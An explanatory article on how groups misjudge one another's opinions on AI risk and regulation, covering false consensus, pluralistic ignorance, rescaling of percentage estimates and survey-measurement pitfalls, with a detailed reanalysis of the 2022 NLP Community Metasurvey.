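# How groups misjudge each other's opinions on AI risk and regulation

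## What it means to misjudge another group's opinion

People disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is and whether governments should regulate it. They also have beliefs about what other groups think. Researchers have beliefs about what the public wants, officials about what voters will accept, and experts in one camp about the experts in another. These beliefs can be wrong. A fairly simple way to measure the error is to ask the members of a group what they think, ask people to guess the result, and compare the two.

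*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The survey, conducted in May and June 2022, asked whether they agreed that scaled-up versions of existing methods, given enough computing power and data, would solve practically any important problem in the field. Of those who took a side, 17% agreed. On average, respondents had predicted that 47% of their colleagues would agree.

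The 17% measures a first-order opinion, what a person thinks about the issue itself, and the 47% measures a second-order belief, what a person believes others think about it. The perception error is the second number minus the first, here an overestimate of 30 percentage points. Some of that error may come from rescaling, the tendency of people who are unsure to shift their guess of any percentage toward a middle value. Neither number shows whether scaling will solve the problems, and a researcher can be right about that while badly misjudging what her colleagues think, or the reverse.

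The NLP researchers were guessing about their own field. Social psychologists call a respondent's own group an ingroup and any other group an outgroup. Outgroup misperception is a perception error about an outgroup. For example, AI safety researchers would be making this error if they guessed that 20% of software engineers want the government to license large AI models when 50% do.

People probably misjudge outgroups more than their own group. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) pooled 434 beliefs about other people, on matters from income to party politics, from studies mostly in economics. Errors about outgroups were much larger than errors about ingroups. Errors were also common overall, with more than half of respondents coming within half a standard deviation of the truth on only a fifth of the main beliefs. For beliefs about other people's opinions, Bursztyn and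 Yang took the truth to be what members of that group had reported in a survey. A perception error is therefore the gap between a guess and a poll result, which is not a direct measure of what people think.

### Two senses of meta-perception

The term meta-perception is common in this literature, but authors define it differently. In the broad sense, it is any belief about what others think, which includes second-order beliefs about AI regulation. For example, an engineer at an AI company might guess that 70% of the public want to slow AI development down.

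In the narrower sense, common in psychology, a meta-perception is a belief about how another group sees one's own group. The same invented engineer has one if he guesses that 70% of the public think AI engineers are reckless. *You are not like the rest of them* (2024), a study of American political partisans, defends the narrow usage because the broad one loses the "meta" part, which is that our belief about the other group concerns how they see us.

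Keeping the two beliefs apart matters more than the choice of word, because they may go wrong under different conditions. Lees and Cikara (2019), in *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts*, ran experiments on the narrow kind, mostly with American Democrats and Republicans. Some participants read that their own party was trying to push through a measure that would hurt the other party, such as forcing a sitting governor from that party to disclose his or her taxes, and estimated how much a member of the other party would dislike it. Others read that the rival party was doing this to theirs and reported how much they disliked it. The estimates were much higher than the reported dislike. This held even when the scenario named the parties only as "Party A" and "Party B", which suggests that participants were drawing on a general idea of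 how parties fight rather than knowledge of the particular rival. But when the scenarios were changed so that the acting party did something cooperative, Lees and Cikara found no credible sign of error.

None of that is evidence about AI, but it raises the question of whether the groups in any AI case see each other as competitors. Software engineers and the general public may not, while two camps of experts competing for the same legislators' attention might.

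These sources also use conflicting labels. In *False polarization*, Fernbach and Van Boven (2021) use "first-order" for a guess about what the other side thinks of an issue and "second-order" for a guess about how the other side feels toward oneself. Michael and colleagues instead refer to "object-level" and "sociological" beliefs.

### False consensus and the sandwich board

People who hold a view tend to think it has more support than people who reject it do. Psychologists call this false consensus. In a hypothetical example, researchers who favor a moratorium on training larger AI models guess that 60% of their colleagues favor one too, while researchers who oppose it guess 30%.

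*The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) named the effect and reported four studies with Stanford undergraduates. In the first, 320 students read one of four short stories that ended in a choice, estimated what share of their peers would choose each option, and then gave their own choice. In one story, a man outside a supermarket asks to use the reader's filmed remarks in a commercial. Students who would have signed the release estimated that 76% of their peers would sign, compared with an estimate of 57% from students who would have refused. In the second study, 80 students described themselves on a long list of traits, habits and expectations and estimated how common each was among college students. On 32 of the 34 usable items, students who placed themselves in a category thought it was more common than the other students did.

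The sandwich-board studies addressed the worry that these results are an artifact of questionnaires about imaginary situations. In the third study, 104 students read about a request to walk around campus for 30 minutes wearing a large advertising board, and said what they would do. In the fourth, another 80 students came for what they thought was research on communication techniques, and an experimenter actually asked them to wear the board along a marked route and tally the comments they got. They could decline and still receive course credit. The students marked their decision privately on a form, then estimated how many others would agree. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half of them and "Repent" for the other half.

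| Sign (fourth study, 40 students each) | Share who agreed to wear it | Estimate by those who agreed | Estimate by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eat at Joe's" | 70% | 60.8% | 43.3% |
| "Repent" | 50% | 63.5% | 23.3% |

Averaged over the two signs, students who agreed thought that 62.2% would agree, and students who refused thought that 33.0% would. The hypothetical version had produced nearly the same figures, 61.4% and 30.4%. Students on average believed that most others would make the same choice they had, whether they agreed or refused and for both signs.

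Ross and colleagues also had the students rate the personalities of two supposed earlier participants, one who had agreed and one who had refused. The students who refused drew stronger conclusions about the person who had agreed. Those who agreed, if anything, drew slightly stronger conclusions about the one who had refused. On the whole, people found the choice they had not made more revealing of character. Of the paper's findings, this is perhaps the closest to how rival camps talk about one another.

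The false consensus effect, as Ross and colleagues describe it, is relative. A man who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few people would join him. They claim only that he thinks tightrope walking is less rare than other people think it is. Someone can therefore show false consensus while underestimating how many people agree with him. The students who agreed to advertise Joe's did this when they guessed that 61% of students would agree, since 70% did.

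It is hard to judge from these 1977 studies how large the effect would be for opinions on AI policy. In the first study, the story about a public policy question, a referendum on funding for space exploration, produced the smallest difference between the two sides' estimates, about 9 points compared with 18 to 22 for the other three stories. But the effect clearly extends to political opinions, since in the second study supporters of women's liberation estimated its support among students 24 points higher than non-supporters did.

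### Pluralistic ignorance, sometimes in the same data

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most members think. An AI company would be an example if most employees privately wanted outside audits of its models, but most of them believed they were in the minority.

Pluralistic ignorance is an older idea than false consensus. According to the review *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), the social psychologist Floyd Allport described an "illusion of universality of opinions" in 1924, and the term "pluralistic ignorance" first appeared in a 1931 book he wrote with his student Daniel Katz. Katz had surveyed white fraternity members at an American university. Most said they had no personal objection to admitting members of racial minorities, yet most consistently voted to keep them out. Those open to admission were the majority but thought they were a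 minority. The word "ignorance" is slightly misleading, since the people concerned are confident in their mistaken belief.

False consensus and pluralistic ignorance can occur together, even though people think others are like them in the first and different from them in the second, because the two terms describe different features of the same set of guesses. False consensus is a link between people's own views and their estimates, so that supporters guess higher than opponents. Pluralistic ignorance is a gap between the average of all the estimates and the group's real position.

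The "Eat at Joe's" students showed both false consensus and a collective error. Those who agreed guessed 17.5 points higher than those who refused, but both sides guessed too low. Weighted by the size of the two sides, the average guess was about 56%, some 14 points below the 70% who had agreed. For "Repent", the two sides' estimates were 40 points apart, but the average guess of about 43% was only 7 points below the true 50%. A larger false-consensus effect can therefore occur with a smaller collective error.

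*A century of pluralistic ignorance* goes further and treats the errors of false consensus as canceling out across a group. That seems too strong. The errors cancel if the two sides are equally large and err equally far in opposite directions. Suppose instead that 80% of a group support a rule, and that every supporter overestimates support by 10 points while every opponent underestimates it by 10. False consensus alone would then make the average guess 6 points too high.

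On average, the NLP researchers predicted that 47% of their field believed in scaling, but 17% did. The result fits pluralistic ignorance in that they made a large error about their own field. It is a milder case than the fraternity because the average prediction still put believers in the minority. The two averages cannot show whether false consensus was also present. Testing for that requires splitting the predictions by what each respondent thought about scaling.

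### Opinion gaps and perception errors

Perceived polarization is how far apart respondents believe two groups are, which may differ from the actual distance between them. In a hypothetical case where 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans want mandatory safety tests for AI models, but voters guess 75% and 25%, the actual distance is 10 percentage points and the perceived distance is 50.

The perceived distance between two groups depends on a guess about each, so people can exaggerate it by misjudging their own side as well as their opponents. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* reports that studies which find exaggerated polarization between groups routinely find pluralistic ignorance within them too. The exaggeration is well documented in American party politics. Fernbach and Van Boven describe an analysis of national election surveys from 1960 to 2008 in which Democrats and Republicans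 typically perceived about twice the actual distance between the parties. This is usually called "false polarization", a label Fernbach and Van Boven find somewhat misleading because the parties do differ and have moved apart.

Most of the evidence about AI depends on the distinction between an opinion gap and a perception error, either of which can exist without the other. An opinion gap is the difference between two groups' own opinions on an issue. A perception error is the difference between what people believe a group thinks and what its members report.

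Two groups can disagree strongly and still judge each other's opinions accurately. If 85% of one group and 25% of another want a law, and each group guesses the other's figure correctly, the opinion gap is 60 points and the perception error is zero. Similarly, researchers in the NLP survey were divided over whether understanding the possible development of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with abilities as broad as a human's) should be a significant priority for the field, but 58% agreed that it should, and the average prediction was 56%.

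Two groups can also agree without knowing it. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes a study of Jews and Arabs during the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The vast majority on both sides opposed violence, but each side significantly underestimated the other's opposition.

A poll showing that AI researchers worry less about some risk than the public does only establishes that their opinions differ. The researchers may know exactly how worried the public is. To find out whether they misjudge the public, someone has to ask them to estimate its opinion, and few people have done this for AI. Telling each group what the other thinks can correct a misperception, but it doesn't remove a real disagreement.

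### Why it might matter for AI policy

*Why partisans feel hated* links exaggerated beliefs about opponents in American party politics to an unwillingness to engage or compromise with them. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* argues that people are slower to act on climate change when they do not know others share their concern. By analogy, AI groups that want the same rule may fail to form a coalition because each expects the other to refuse, and people who worry about AI may keep quiet because they think they are alone. An official who underestimates public support for regulation may drop a bill that voters would have accepted. These are hypotheses, and each needs evidence both that the people concerned misjudge one another and that they would act differently if they did not.

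## How the error is measured, and how the measurement can mislead

To measure the error, a researcher defines the target group, polls it, asks respondents to estimate its answers to the same question, and subtracts the poll result from the average guess. Most of the problems arise in the first three steps.

"AI researchers" might mean professors, engineers at AI companies, or anyone who has published a paper on machine learning, and these people may well disagree about regulation. If respondents picture a different group from the one polled, the difference between their guesses and the poll result doesn't measure anyone's mistake. Michael and colleagues asked NLP researchers to guess the opinions of a definite group. It was the 6,323 people who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years in the publications of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's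 main professional society.

The figure for the group's own opinion can also be inaccurate. Michael and colleagues analyzed answers from 327 researchers, about 5% of that group. Of the respondents, 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members, and 8% lived in Asia or the Pacific, compared with 26%. Twitter was the most common way respondents had heard about the survey. A respondent who correctly estimated opinion in the whole field could therefore appear mistaken when compared with this sample.

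Respondents should also estimate answers to the same question the group answered, and that question should be specific. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* describes an experiment in which some people got a general version of a question and others a specific one. The general version, which left more room for interpretation, produced more false consensus. People who chose different options had tended to interpret the options differently. If a survey asks whether "AI should be regulated", a supporter may picture a duty to report accidents, while an opponent pictures a government license for every model. Each may be right about how popular the proposal they have in mind is.

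A guess and the figure it is compared with can also have different denominators. Michael and colleagues asked what percentage of the target group would agree with each statement, but they reported agreement as a percentage of those who took a side, excluding people who called the question ill-posed, said they knew too little, or preferred not to answer. If 60 out of 100 people agree, 20 disagree and 20 decline to choose, agreement is 60% of the whole group but 75% of those who took a side. A guess of 60% is exactly right by the first count and 15 points too low by the second.

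The order of the questions seems to matter less. *False Consensus Effect*, a textbook chapter by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, reports that a 1985 meta-analysis found no evidence that people project their own opinion more if they have just stated it.

### Worked examples for one group and for two

Suppose that 70 of the 100 people in a group support a rule on AI and 30 oppose it. Each supporter estimates that 60% of the group support the rule, and each opponent estimates 40%. The average estimate is

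(70 × 60% + 30 × 40%) / 100 = 54%.

Actual support in the group is 70%, but members estimate it at 54% on average. The perception error is 54 − 70 = −16, so the group underestimates its own support by 16 percentage points. Supporters estimate 60% and opponents estimate 40%, so the false-consensus difference is 60 − 40 = 20 points. The two errors occur together, as they did in the "Eat at Joe's" sign study.

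Now suppose that supporters are twice as likely as opponents to answer the survey. Among those who answer, support is about 82% and the average estimate is about 56%. The apparent error is now −26 points, although nobody has changed their opinion or estimate. The false-consensus difference is still 20 points, because it compares the average estimates of supporters and opponents and doesn't depend on how many of each took part.

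When a study covers two groups, the error has to be calculated separately for each. Suppose that 70% of one party and 60% of another support the rule, and that voters on average guess 75% and 40%. The errors are +5 and −20 points. The parties are actually 10 points apart, but voters think they are 35 points apart. Of the 25 points of exaggeration, 5 come from misjudging the first party and 20 from misjudging the second. A researcher who asked only about the distance between the parties would miss that voters are nearly right about the first.

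### Percentages, buckets and scales

In the simplest format, respondents give a number between 0 and 100, often as "out of every 100 people". This allows exact subtraction but requires more precision than most people have.

Michael and colleagues instead offered five buckets (0–20%, 20–40% and so on) and counted each answer as the midpoint of its bucket. Buckets are easier for respondents, and the rounding errors tend to cancel out when guesses vary a lot, but less so when guesses cluster near a border. In the invented group, all the estimates lie exactly on borders. If everyone picked the lower bucket, supporters would count as 50% and opponents as 30%, for an average of 44%. If everyone picked the higher one, the average would be 64%. The same beliefs could therefore show up as an underestimate of 26 points or of 6.

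Buckets also limit the average estimate, which cannot go above 90% or below 10%. If respondents all know that 97% of a group agree, they will choose 80–100%, which counts as 90%, so they will appear to underestimate agreement by 7 points.

Other surveys use a scale, say from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 7 for "strongly agree", and ask where the average member of the group stands. The error is then in scale points, which can't be converted into percentages without knowing how the answers are spread. An average of 4 could mean that everyone is indifferent or that the group is split between strong supporters and strong opponents. Some researchers instead ask respondents to place a number of imaginary group members along the scale, which takes longer but records a guess about the whole distribution. Percentages, however, don't measure how strongly people hold their opinions, so a respondent can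 be right that 70% support a rule but badly wrong about how much those supporters care.

### One's own opinion as evidence

The word "false" in "false consensus" is open to a good objection. The more common a view is in a group, the more likely any given member is to hold it, so finding one person who holds it is some evidence that it is common. The psychologist Dawes (1999) points out that people call this inference a false consensus effect when that one person is oneself.

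Consider someone who knows nothing about a group except that she belongs to it, and who thinks every level of support from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. She then notices that she supports the rule herself. She was nine times as likely to turn out a supporter in a group with 90% support as in one with 10%, so she should now give the higher levels more weight. The best estimate works out as

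(supporters seen + 1) / (people seen + 2).

A supporter who knows only her own opinion should estimate that 2/3 of people are supporters. An opponent who knows only his own should estimate 1/3. Their estimates differ by 33 points even though neither has reasoned badly.

Under the same formula, the justified difference between supporters' and opponents' estimates is 1 / (people seen + 2), counting oneself among the people seen, so it shrinks as people learn more opinions. If each person also knows the opinions of ten randomly chosen members, the difference falls to about 8 points, and with fifty it falls to about 2. The 20-point difference in the invented group would be reasonable for people who knew only their own opinion and two others. Colleagues who have worked together for years know far more than that, although the people we know are seldom a random sample.

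In the sandwich-board study by Ross and colleagues, the two sides' estimates for the "Repent" sign were 40 points apart, more than the 33 points that someone with a uniform prior could justify under the argument. But a student who expected either nearly everyone to agree or nearly everyone to refuse could justify a larger difference, so one item can't settle the matter.

*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, a study of how far people share concepts such as those of animals and politicians, found that participants estimated about two thirds of others would give the same answer as they did, close to the 2/3 that Dawes's argument recommends. Their estimates stayed near this figure when the real share was anywhere from almost nobody to about 80%, and rose only for the items with the most agreement. They may not have reasoned as Dawes did, though. Someone who expects two thirds to agree with her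 on every question, including those where almost nobody does, is using little information beyond her own answer.

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, tested for projection beyond what Dawes's argument justifies. The test needs many items because it measures how a person's errors relate to her own answers. Take Dawes's ideal reasoner, who estimates 2/3 support for every statement she accepts and 1/3 for every statement she rejects. If her prior is right, the statements she accepts will average 2/3 support in the group. Her estimates will be too high for some and too low for others, but the errors will cancel, and the same goes for the statements she rejects. So her errors should be unrelated to her own answers. A person who, on average, overestimates support for the statements she accepts and underestimates it for the ones she rejects is giving her own opinion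 too much weight.

Krueger and Clement had participants estimate how many people agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality inventory. Some participants were taught about the bias beforehand, some got feedback on how many people actually agreed, and some got both. All three groups still showed the bias. Krueger and Clement took this as support for the view that people are egocentric and that their projection only looks like sound statistical inference. The feedback result is probably harder for a defender of Dawes to explain than the teaching result, since people with better information should rely less on their own answers. A survey with one question about AI can show false consensus in the sense of Ross and colleagues, but it can't show whether the projection is excessive.

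### Rescaling

Because rescaling pulls uncertain guesses toward the middle, people overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017) proposed in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* that this effect explains most of people's apparent ignorance about the size of social groups.

They give the example of someone estimating what share of Americans are Cambodian American. She has met hardly any, which suggests a figure below 1%. But she also knows that most groups people ask about are bigger than that, and that her acquaintances are a small and patchy sample, so it is sensible for her to guess higher. The true figure is about 0.07%, so adjusting upward makes her answer worse in this case, although the same habit reduces her errors across many questions.

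Their formula uses odds, meaning the share who are in a group divided by the share who are not. A share of 80% has odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds is the logarithm of that ratio, which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. In words, the formula is

log-odds of the estimate = g × log-odds of the true share + (1 − g) × log-odds of a default value.

The default is what the person expects a typical percentage to be, and g is the weight she gives to her information about the particular group. She reports what she perceives if g is 1, and gives the default regardless of what she perceives if g is 0. Landy and colleagues write the weight as γ and the log-odds of the default as ln δ. They note that 50% is a natural default, because every question about a group's share can also be asked about everyone outside the group, and the two shares average 50%.

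With g = 0.5 and a default of 50%, the estimated odds are the square root of the true odds. A true share of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) is estimated as 67% (2 to 1), and a true share of 20% is estimated as 33%. Both estimates are 13 points off, even though the person making them holds no false belief about either group in particular.

A 2022 YouGov poll shows how well this can work. Americans estimated the size of 43 groups, and their average estimates for some small ones were far too high. The last column below applies the formula with g = 0.25 and a default of 50%.

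| Group | True share of US adults | Average estimate | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian | 3% | 30% | 30% |
| Bisexual | 4% | 29% | 31% |
| Transgender | 0.6% | 21% | 22% |

The weight of 0.25 happens to suit these three rows, so the close match is weaker evidence than it looks. Landy and colleagues tested the formula more rigorously with two large surveys. In the first, 11,527 people in 14 countries answered questions about various groups, and their average estimates erred in the expected direction on 95 of 98 items. The typical error was 17 percentage points when measured against the true shares, but only 6 against what the formula gives for a perfectly informed person who rescales. In the second, 38,339 people in 20 European countries estimated what share of the population was foreign-born, and the corresponding errors were 9 and 5 points.

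The remaining errors often had the opposite sign. In the 14-country survey, people in every country overestimated its share of immigrants, in some cases by a factor of eight. After Landy and colleagues allowed for rescaling, most countries' estimates were lower than expected for a group of that size. Explaining the original overestimates by fear of immigrants would therefore require explaining why people didn't overestimate more.

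*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. Rescaling explained the errors far better than biases about specific groups did. People also made the same kind of error when estimating nonpolitical quantities, such as the share of Americans who have a valid passport or own a washing machine.

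This does not prove that people are well informed. The formula has two adjustable numbers, and a good fit shows only that the estimates are consistent with people perceiving the true shares and then rescaling them. Landy and colleagues say that perceptions are probably somewhat biased, and that the model can include this. The surveys also did not ask about opinions, so applying the formula to opinions is an assumption. It is plausible because estimating how many people want AI companies to face audits, like estimating how many own a washing machine, means judging an uncertain percentage.

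It is also unclear whether the distortion is in people's beliefs or only in how they report them. *Neural variability in the default mode network compresses with increasing belief precision* describes a task in which people estimated the share of blue marbles in a jar. The less accurate participants made most of their errors on jars with hardly any blue marbles or almost only blue ones, and their estimates were too close to the middle. Some earlier studies found that this pull toward the middle disappears when people answer in words, which would mean it arises in reporting. But in the marble task, brain activity while participants were still sampling, before they entered an estimate, predicted the size of their errors, which suggests that the belief itself was distorted. The difference matters for politics because people can act on a distorted belief, while a distortion that arises only when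 they fill in a survey may not affect what they do.

### Telling rescaling from a false belief

In the invented group, 70% support the rule and the average estimate is 54%. Rescaling with g = 0.5 would by itself give an estimate of 60%, which accounts for 10 points of the 16-point error. But a researcher with only this one question cannot know g.

The best remedy is to have the same respondents also estimate neutral percentages with known answers, such as the share of people who hold passports or own pets. Their errors on these comparison items show how strongly they rescale their estimates and toward what default. Researchers could then test whether people misjudge support for AI regulation by more than they misjudge a neutral percentage of the same size.

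Rescaling has a harder time explaining an estimate that is further from 50% than the true figure, or on the other side of 50% from it. In the two-party example, voters estimated 75% when the true figure was 70%, and 40% when it was 60%. Rescaling toward a default of 50% produces neither error. This doesn't rule out rescaling, because the default may not be 50%. If people expect a typical policy to have 30% support, then with g = 0.5 they will estimate a true 60% at about 44%. Comparison items help here too, especially ones about the popularity of other policies.

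Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, use evidence of this kind against Guay and colleagues. In their experiments, participants looked at sets of Black and White faces and estimated the proportion of each. When 45% of the faces were Black, the average estimate of that proportion was above 50%. Kardosh and Sklar argue that rescaling can't explain this, since nobody's default for a minority would be more than half. They think people notice and remember members of minorities more, and so overestimate a minority's share before they give a number in any survey.

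In the same experiments, participants overestimated a 25% share of Black faces by more than a 25% share of White faces. A single rescaling rule should give the same estimate for both. But a similar asymmetry can appear when light and dark gray circles replace the faces, so contrast with the background may be part of the reason. Kardosh and Sklar accept that rescaling also contributes, and the dispute is mostly about how much it leaves unexplained.

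People can also give different estimates for equal groups because they are more uncertain about one of them. Suppose 80% of both AI researchers and the public want a certain rule. Researchers who know their own field well might estimate its support correctly at 80%, but rescale their less certain guess about the public to 67%. They would then perceive a 13-point difference that doesn't exist, only because they know one group better. People who feel threatened by minorities give higher estimates of those groups' size, and Landy and colleagues note that this could reflect either more bias or just more uncertainty. Uncertainty could also partly explain the larger errors about outgroups that Bursztyn and Yang found.

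Rescaling usually makes two groups look more alike. With g = 0.5 for both, people would estimate true shares of 70% and 60% as 60% and 55%, which halves the gap. If people overestimate the gap between two groups, that is therefore often good evidence of something other than rescaling. The exception is when both groups are near the same end of the scale, where rescaling can widen the gap. People would estimate true shares of 99% and 90% as 91% and 75%, so a gap of 9 points grows to 16.

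### Cheerleading and careless answers

Some respondents give answers they don't believe because those answers flatter their side or insult the other, which political scientists call partisan cheerleading. For example, someone who campaigns for a licensing law has a reason to tell a pollster that 80% of the public want it, whatever he privately thinks.

Researchers test whether survey answers are sincere by paying for accuracy. In experiments that Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber published in 2015, small payments for correct answers and for admitting ignorance sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions about politics. Insincere answers can therefore account for a good part of a partisan gap in a survey. But those questions were about facts, not about what the other party thinks. People may be more sincere when they express a low opinion of their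 opponents than when they make claims about the unemployment rate.

If an error persists when respondents are paid for accuracy, they probably mean what they say. If it shrinks, some of them were cheerleading or not trying, but we can't tell which. The form of the payment also matters somewhat. A bonus for landing within five points of the truth rewards people for naming the most likely value. A payment that falls with the square of the error rewards them for naming the average of the values they think possible, which is usually closer to the middle. There is no reason to expect payment to remove rescaling, because it doesn't give people knowledge they lack, and someone who is unsure and wants the money often does best by guessing closer to the middle.

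Careless answers produce the same pattern as rescaling. As *Unrealistic comparative optimism* explains, even unbiased random error pulls average estimates toward the midpoint, because the scale has ends. If the truth is 95%, an answer can be at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low. Suppose 90% of a group support a rule, four fifths of respondents know this, and the rest pick a number at random. The average estimate will be about 82%. Medians are less sensitive to a minority of wild answers, and in YouGov's 2022 data they were closer to the truth than the means.

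Other respondents try hard but have trouble with percentages, and helping them is difficult. In a 2025 experiment with 3,906 Americans, YouGov showed half of them a note before each estimate explaining that 3% of adults is about 7.8 million people, roughly the population of Washington State, and that 20% is one in five. People who saw the note gave lower estimates, which made them more accurate about transgender people and gun owners but less accurate about pet owners and car owners. Their overall error went up. Both examples in the note were low percentages, which may be why it lowered estimates across the board.

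Percentage-point error may be too strict a test. Vartanova et al. (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, argue that people lack the precision of pollsters, but that the way minds handle numbers makes this standard hard to meet. A researcher can ask instead whether respondents rank several policies in the right order of popularity, or know which ones have majority support. Rescaling estimates around 50% changes neither the order nor which policies appear to have a majority, as long as people rescale every item equally. By the majority test, the supporters in the invented group are right that most people agree with them, even though their estimate is 10 points too low, and the opponents are wrong. The voters who think that 40% of the second party support the rule, when 60% do, are also wrong about the majority. For a legislator looking for votes, that is a more serious mistake than guessing 67%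 when the answer is 80%.

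## Language-technology researchers predicting their own field

Michael and colleagues' NLP Community Metasurvey is probably the most detailed comparison of what AI researchers think with what they believe their colleagues think. The only group whose opinions they predicted was their own. The answers date from May and June 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, and when the final paper came out in 2023, Michael and colleagues were already wondering how far opinion had moved.

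Michael and colleagues took the idea from the PhilPapers surveys, in which David Bourget and David Chalmers polled their fellow philosophers on philosophical questions and ran a separate "metasurvey" of what philosophers believed about one another's views. Bourget and Chalmers suspected that a field's received wisdom may rest on "what most people think most people think". Michael and colleagues had the same worry about NLP. A junior researcher might avoid a topic she thinks important because she expects reviewers to dismiss it, or someone might spend half a paper defending a claim that most readers already accept.

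### How the survey worked

Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had published enough recent papers to belong to the target group, and the results cover only them. They read 32 statements in six thematic blocks and marked each one "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". There was no neutral answer, and respondents were instructed to choose a "weakly" option even if they barely leaned one way. At the end of each block, they saw the statements again and estimated what share of researchers would agree or weakly agree with each one, choosing from five ranges of 20 percentage points.

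Michael and colleagues picked the statements from disputes within the field, especially issues on which researchers seemed to see themselves as a minority or to take their own view for granted. That is a sensible way to find misperceptions, but the errors on these 32 statements are probably larger than NLP researchers' errors about one another's views in general.

The survey's organizers recruited respondents through tweets, the ACL's mailing list, flyers and stickers at its 2022 conference in Dublin, and personal invitations to researchers who had published many papers. They promised to give $10 to charity for each response. About three quarters of the respondents used Twitter to follow or discuss NLP. Americans were overrepresented, and academics probably were too.

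### Right about catastrophe, wrong about scaling

The table shows seven of the 32 statements in shortened form. The last column applies the rescaling formula to actual agreement, with g = 0.5 and a default of 50%, and is not from the paper.

| Statement | Average prediction | Actual agreement | Perception error (points) | Rescaling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% | +30 | 31% |
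| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% | −2 | 54% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% | +1 | 43% |
| AI could plausibly bring change this century on the scale of the Industrial Revolution | 57% | 73% | −16 | 62% |
| Governments should regulate the development and deployment of NLP systems | 35% | 41% | −6 | 45% |
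| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) | 65% | 88% | −23 | 73% |
| The field should draw more on neighboring disciplines | 53% | 82% | −29 | 68% |

About a third of respondents thought an AI catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war was plausible, and the average prediction of that share was off by one percentage point. Predictions about AGI were nearly as accurate. The largest error in the survey was on scaling, where the average prediction was 30 points too high. Far fewer researchers than their colleagues expected believed that existing methods plus more computing power would be enough.

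The catastrophe result calls for some caution because respondents interpreted the statement differently. Some found it ridiculous because nobody would give an AI control of nuclear weapons. Others thought that an AI system supplying one minor indicator could cause disaster by making a mistake in a tense enough situation. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary by one of the survey's authors, mentions people who imagined a system failing in unfamiliar conditions and setting off a weapons launch. "Plausible" can also mean either "possible" or "likely". The 37% prediction matches the result, but some of the people who made it may have interpreted the statement differently from those whose answers they were predicting.

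### How much rescaling explains

Michael and colleagues suggest that some of the errors may come from predictions drifting toward 50% when people are uncertain. Consistent with this, the average prediction was closer to 50% than actual agreement was for 23 of the 32 statements, and further away for only seven.

With g = 0.5, rescaling turns 17% into 31%, which accounts for 14 of the 30 points of error on scaling. It accounts for about half of the error on neighboring disciplines and about two thirds of the errors on benchmarks and on revolutionary change.

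The value of 0.5 for g is an assumption. A least-squares fit of the formula to the published averages for all 32 statements gives a g of about 0.4 and a default of about 45%. With those values, the formula gives 57% for revolutionary change and 66% for benchmarks, compared with average predictions of 57% and 65%, so uncertainty alone can explain both errors. For scaling, the formula gives 33%, which leaves 14 points unexplained. If anything, the fit overstates the effect of rescaling, because any real misjudgment toward the middle also lowers g.

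The order of the predictions is better evidence that the scaling error was real. The same block of the survey contained three statements favoring a larger role for linguistics, cognitive science or expert design.

| Statement | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| Some important problems will require explicit representations of language structure | 38% | 50% |
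| Some important problems will require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts | 37% | 51% |
| One of the five most-cited systems of 2030 will probably draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 42% | 61% |

(The body of the paper gives 31% as the average prediction for expert-designed assumptions, but its figures show 37%, and the appendix's description of the errors in this block fits 37%.)

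Respondents expected the scaling claim to be the most popular of the four, but it was by far the least popular. Rescaling can't produce that mistake, because it keeps the claims in the same order. It also can't produce the errors of 12 and 14 points on statements that split the field in half, because it leaves a true 50% unchanged when the default is 50%.

Michael and colleagues also asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, and had respondents rank the options by expected popularity instead of guessing percentages. The most common answer, chosen by 33%, was better problem formulation and task design. Only 12% of respondents expected that answer to be the most popular. As a group, respondents expected hardware and data scaling to rank first. A fifth of respondents put "other" at the top, which Michael and colleagues took as a sign that these people had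 filled in the list backwards. Reversing those lists barely changed the overall pattern.

The error was smaller for a milder claim. On average, researchers predicted that 58% would agree that the field focuses too much on scaling, and 72% did. Rescaling with g = 0.5 would give 62%, which explains most of the gap. Researchers seem to have judged their colleagues' general mood about scaling fairly well but overestimated how many took the extreme position.

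### Who made the scaling error

False consensus can't explain the overestimate. Of those who took a side, 83% rejected the scaling claim, and if they had projected their own view onto others, they should have guessed too low. Even if every believer in scaling chose the top bucket, which counts as 90%, the people who rejected the claim must have guessed about 38% on average to bring the overall figure to 47%. That is at least twice the actual share of 17%.

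The same reasoning applies to the question about neighboring disciplines. Even if every opponent had chosen the lowest bucket, supporters' average guess could not have been above about 62%, while actual agreement was 82%. Like the scaling result, this is a mild case of pluralistic ignorance.

Among the men surveyed, 42% agreed that NLP will need explicit language structure, compared with 65% of the women. The average prediction was 38%, close to the figure for men. The survey contained no questions about what men or women in particular think, so it is unknown whether either sex misjudges the other.

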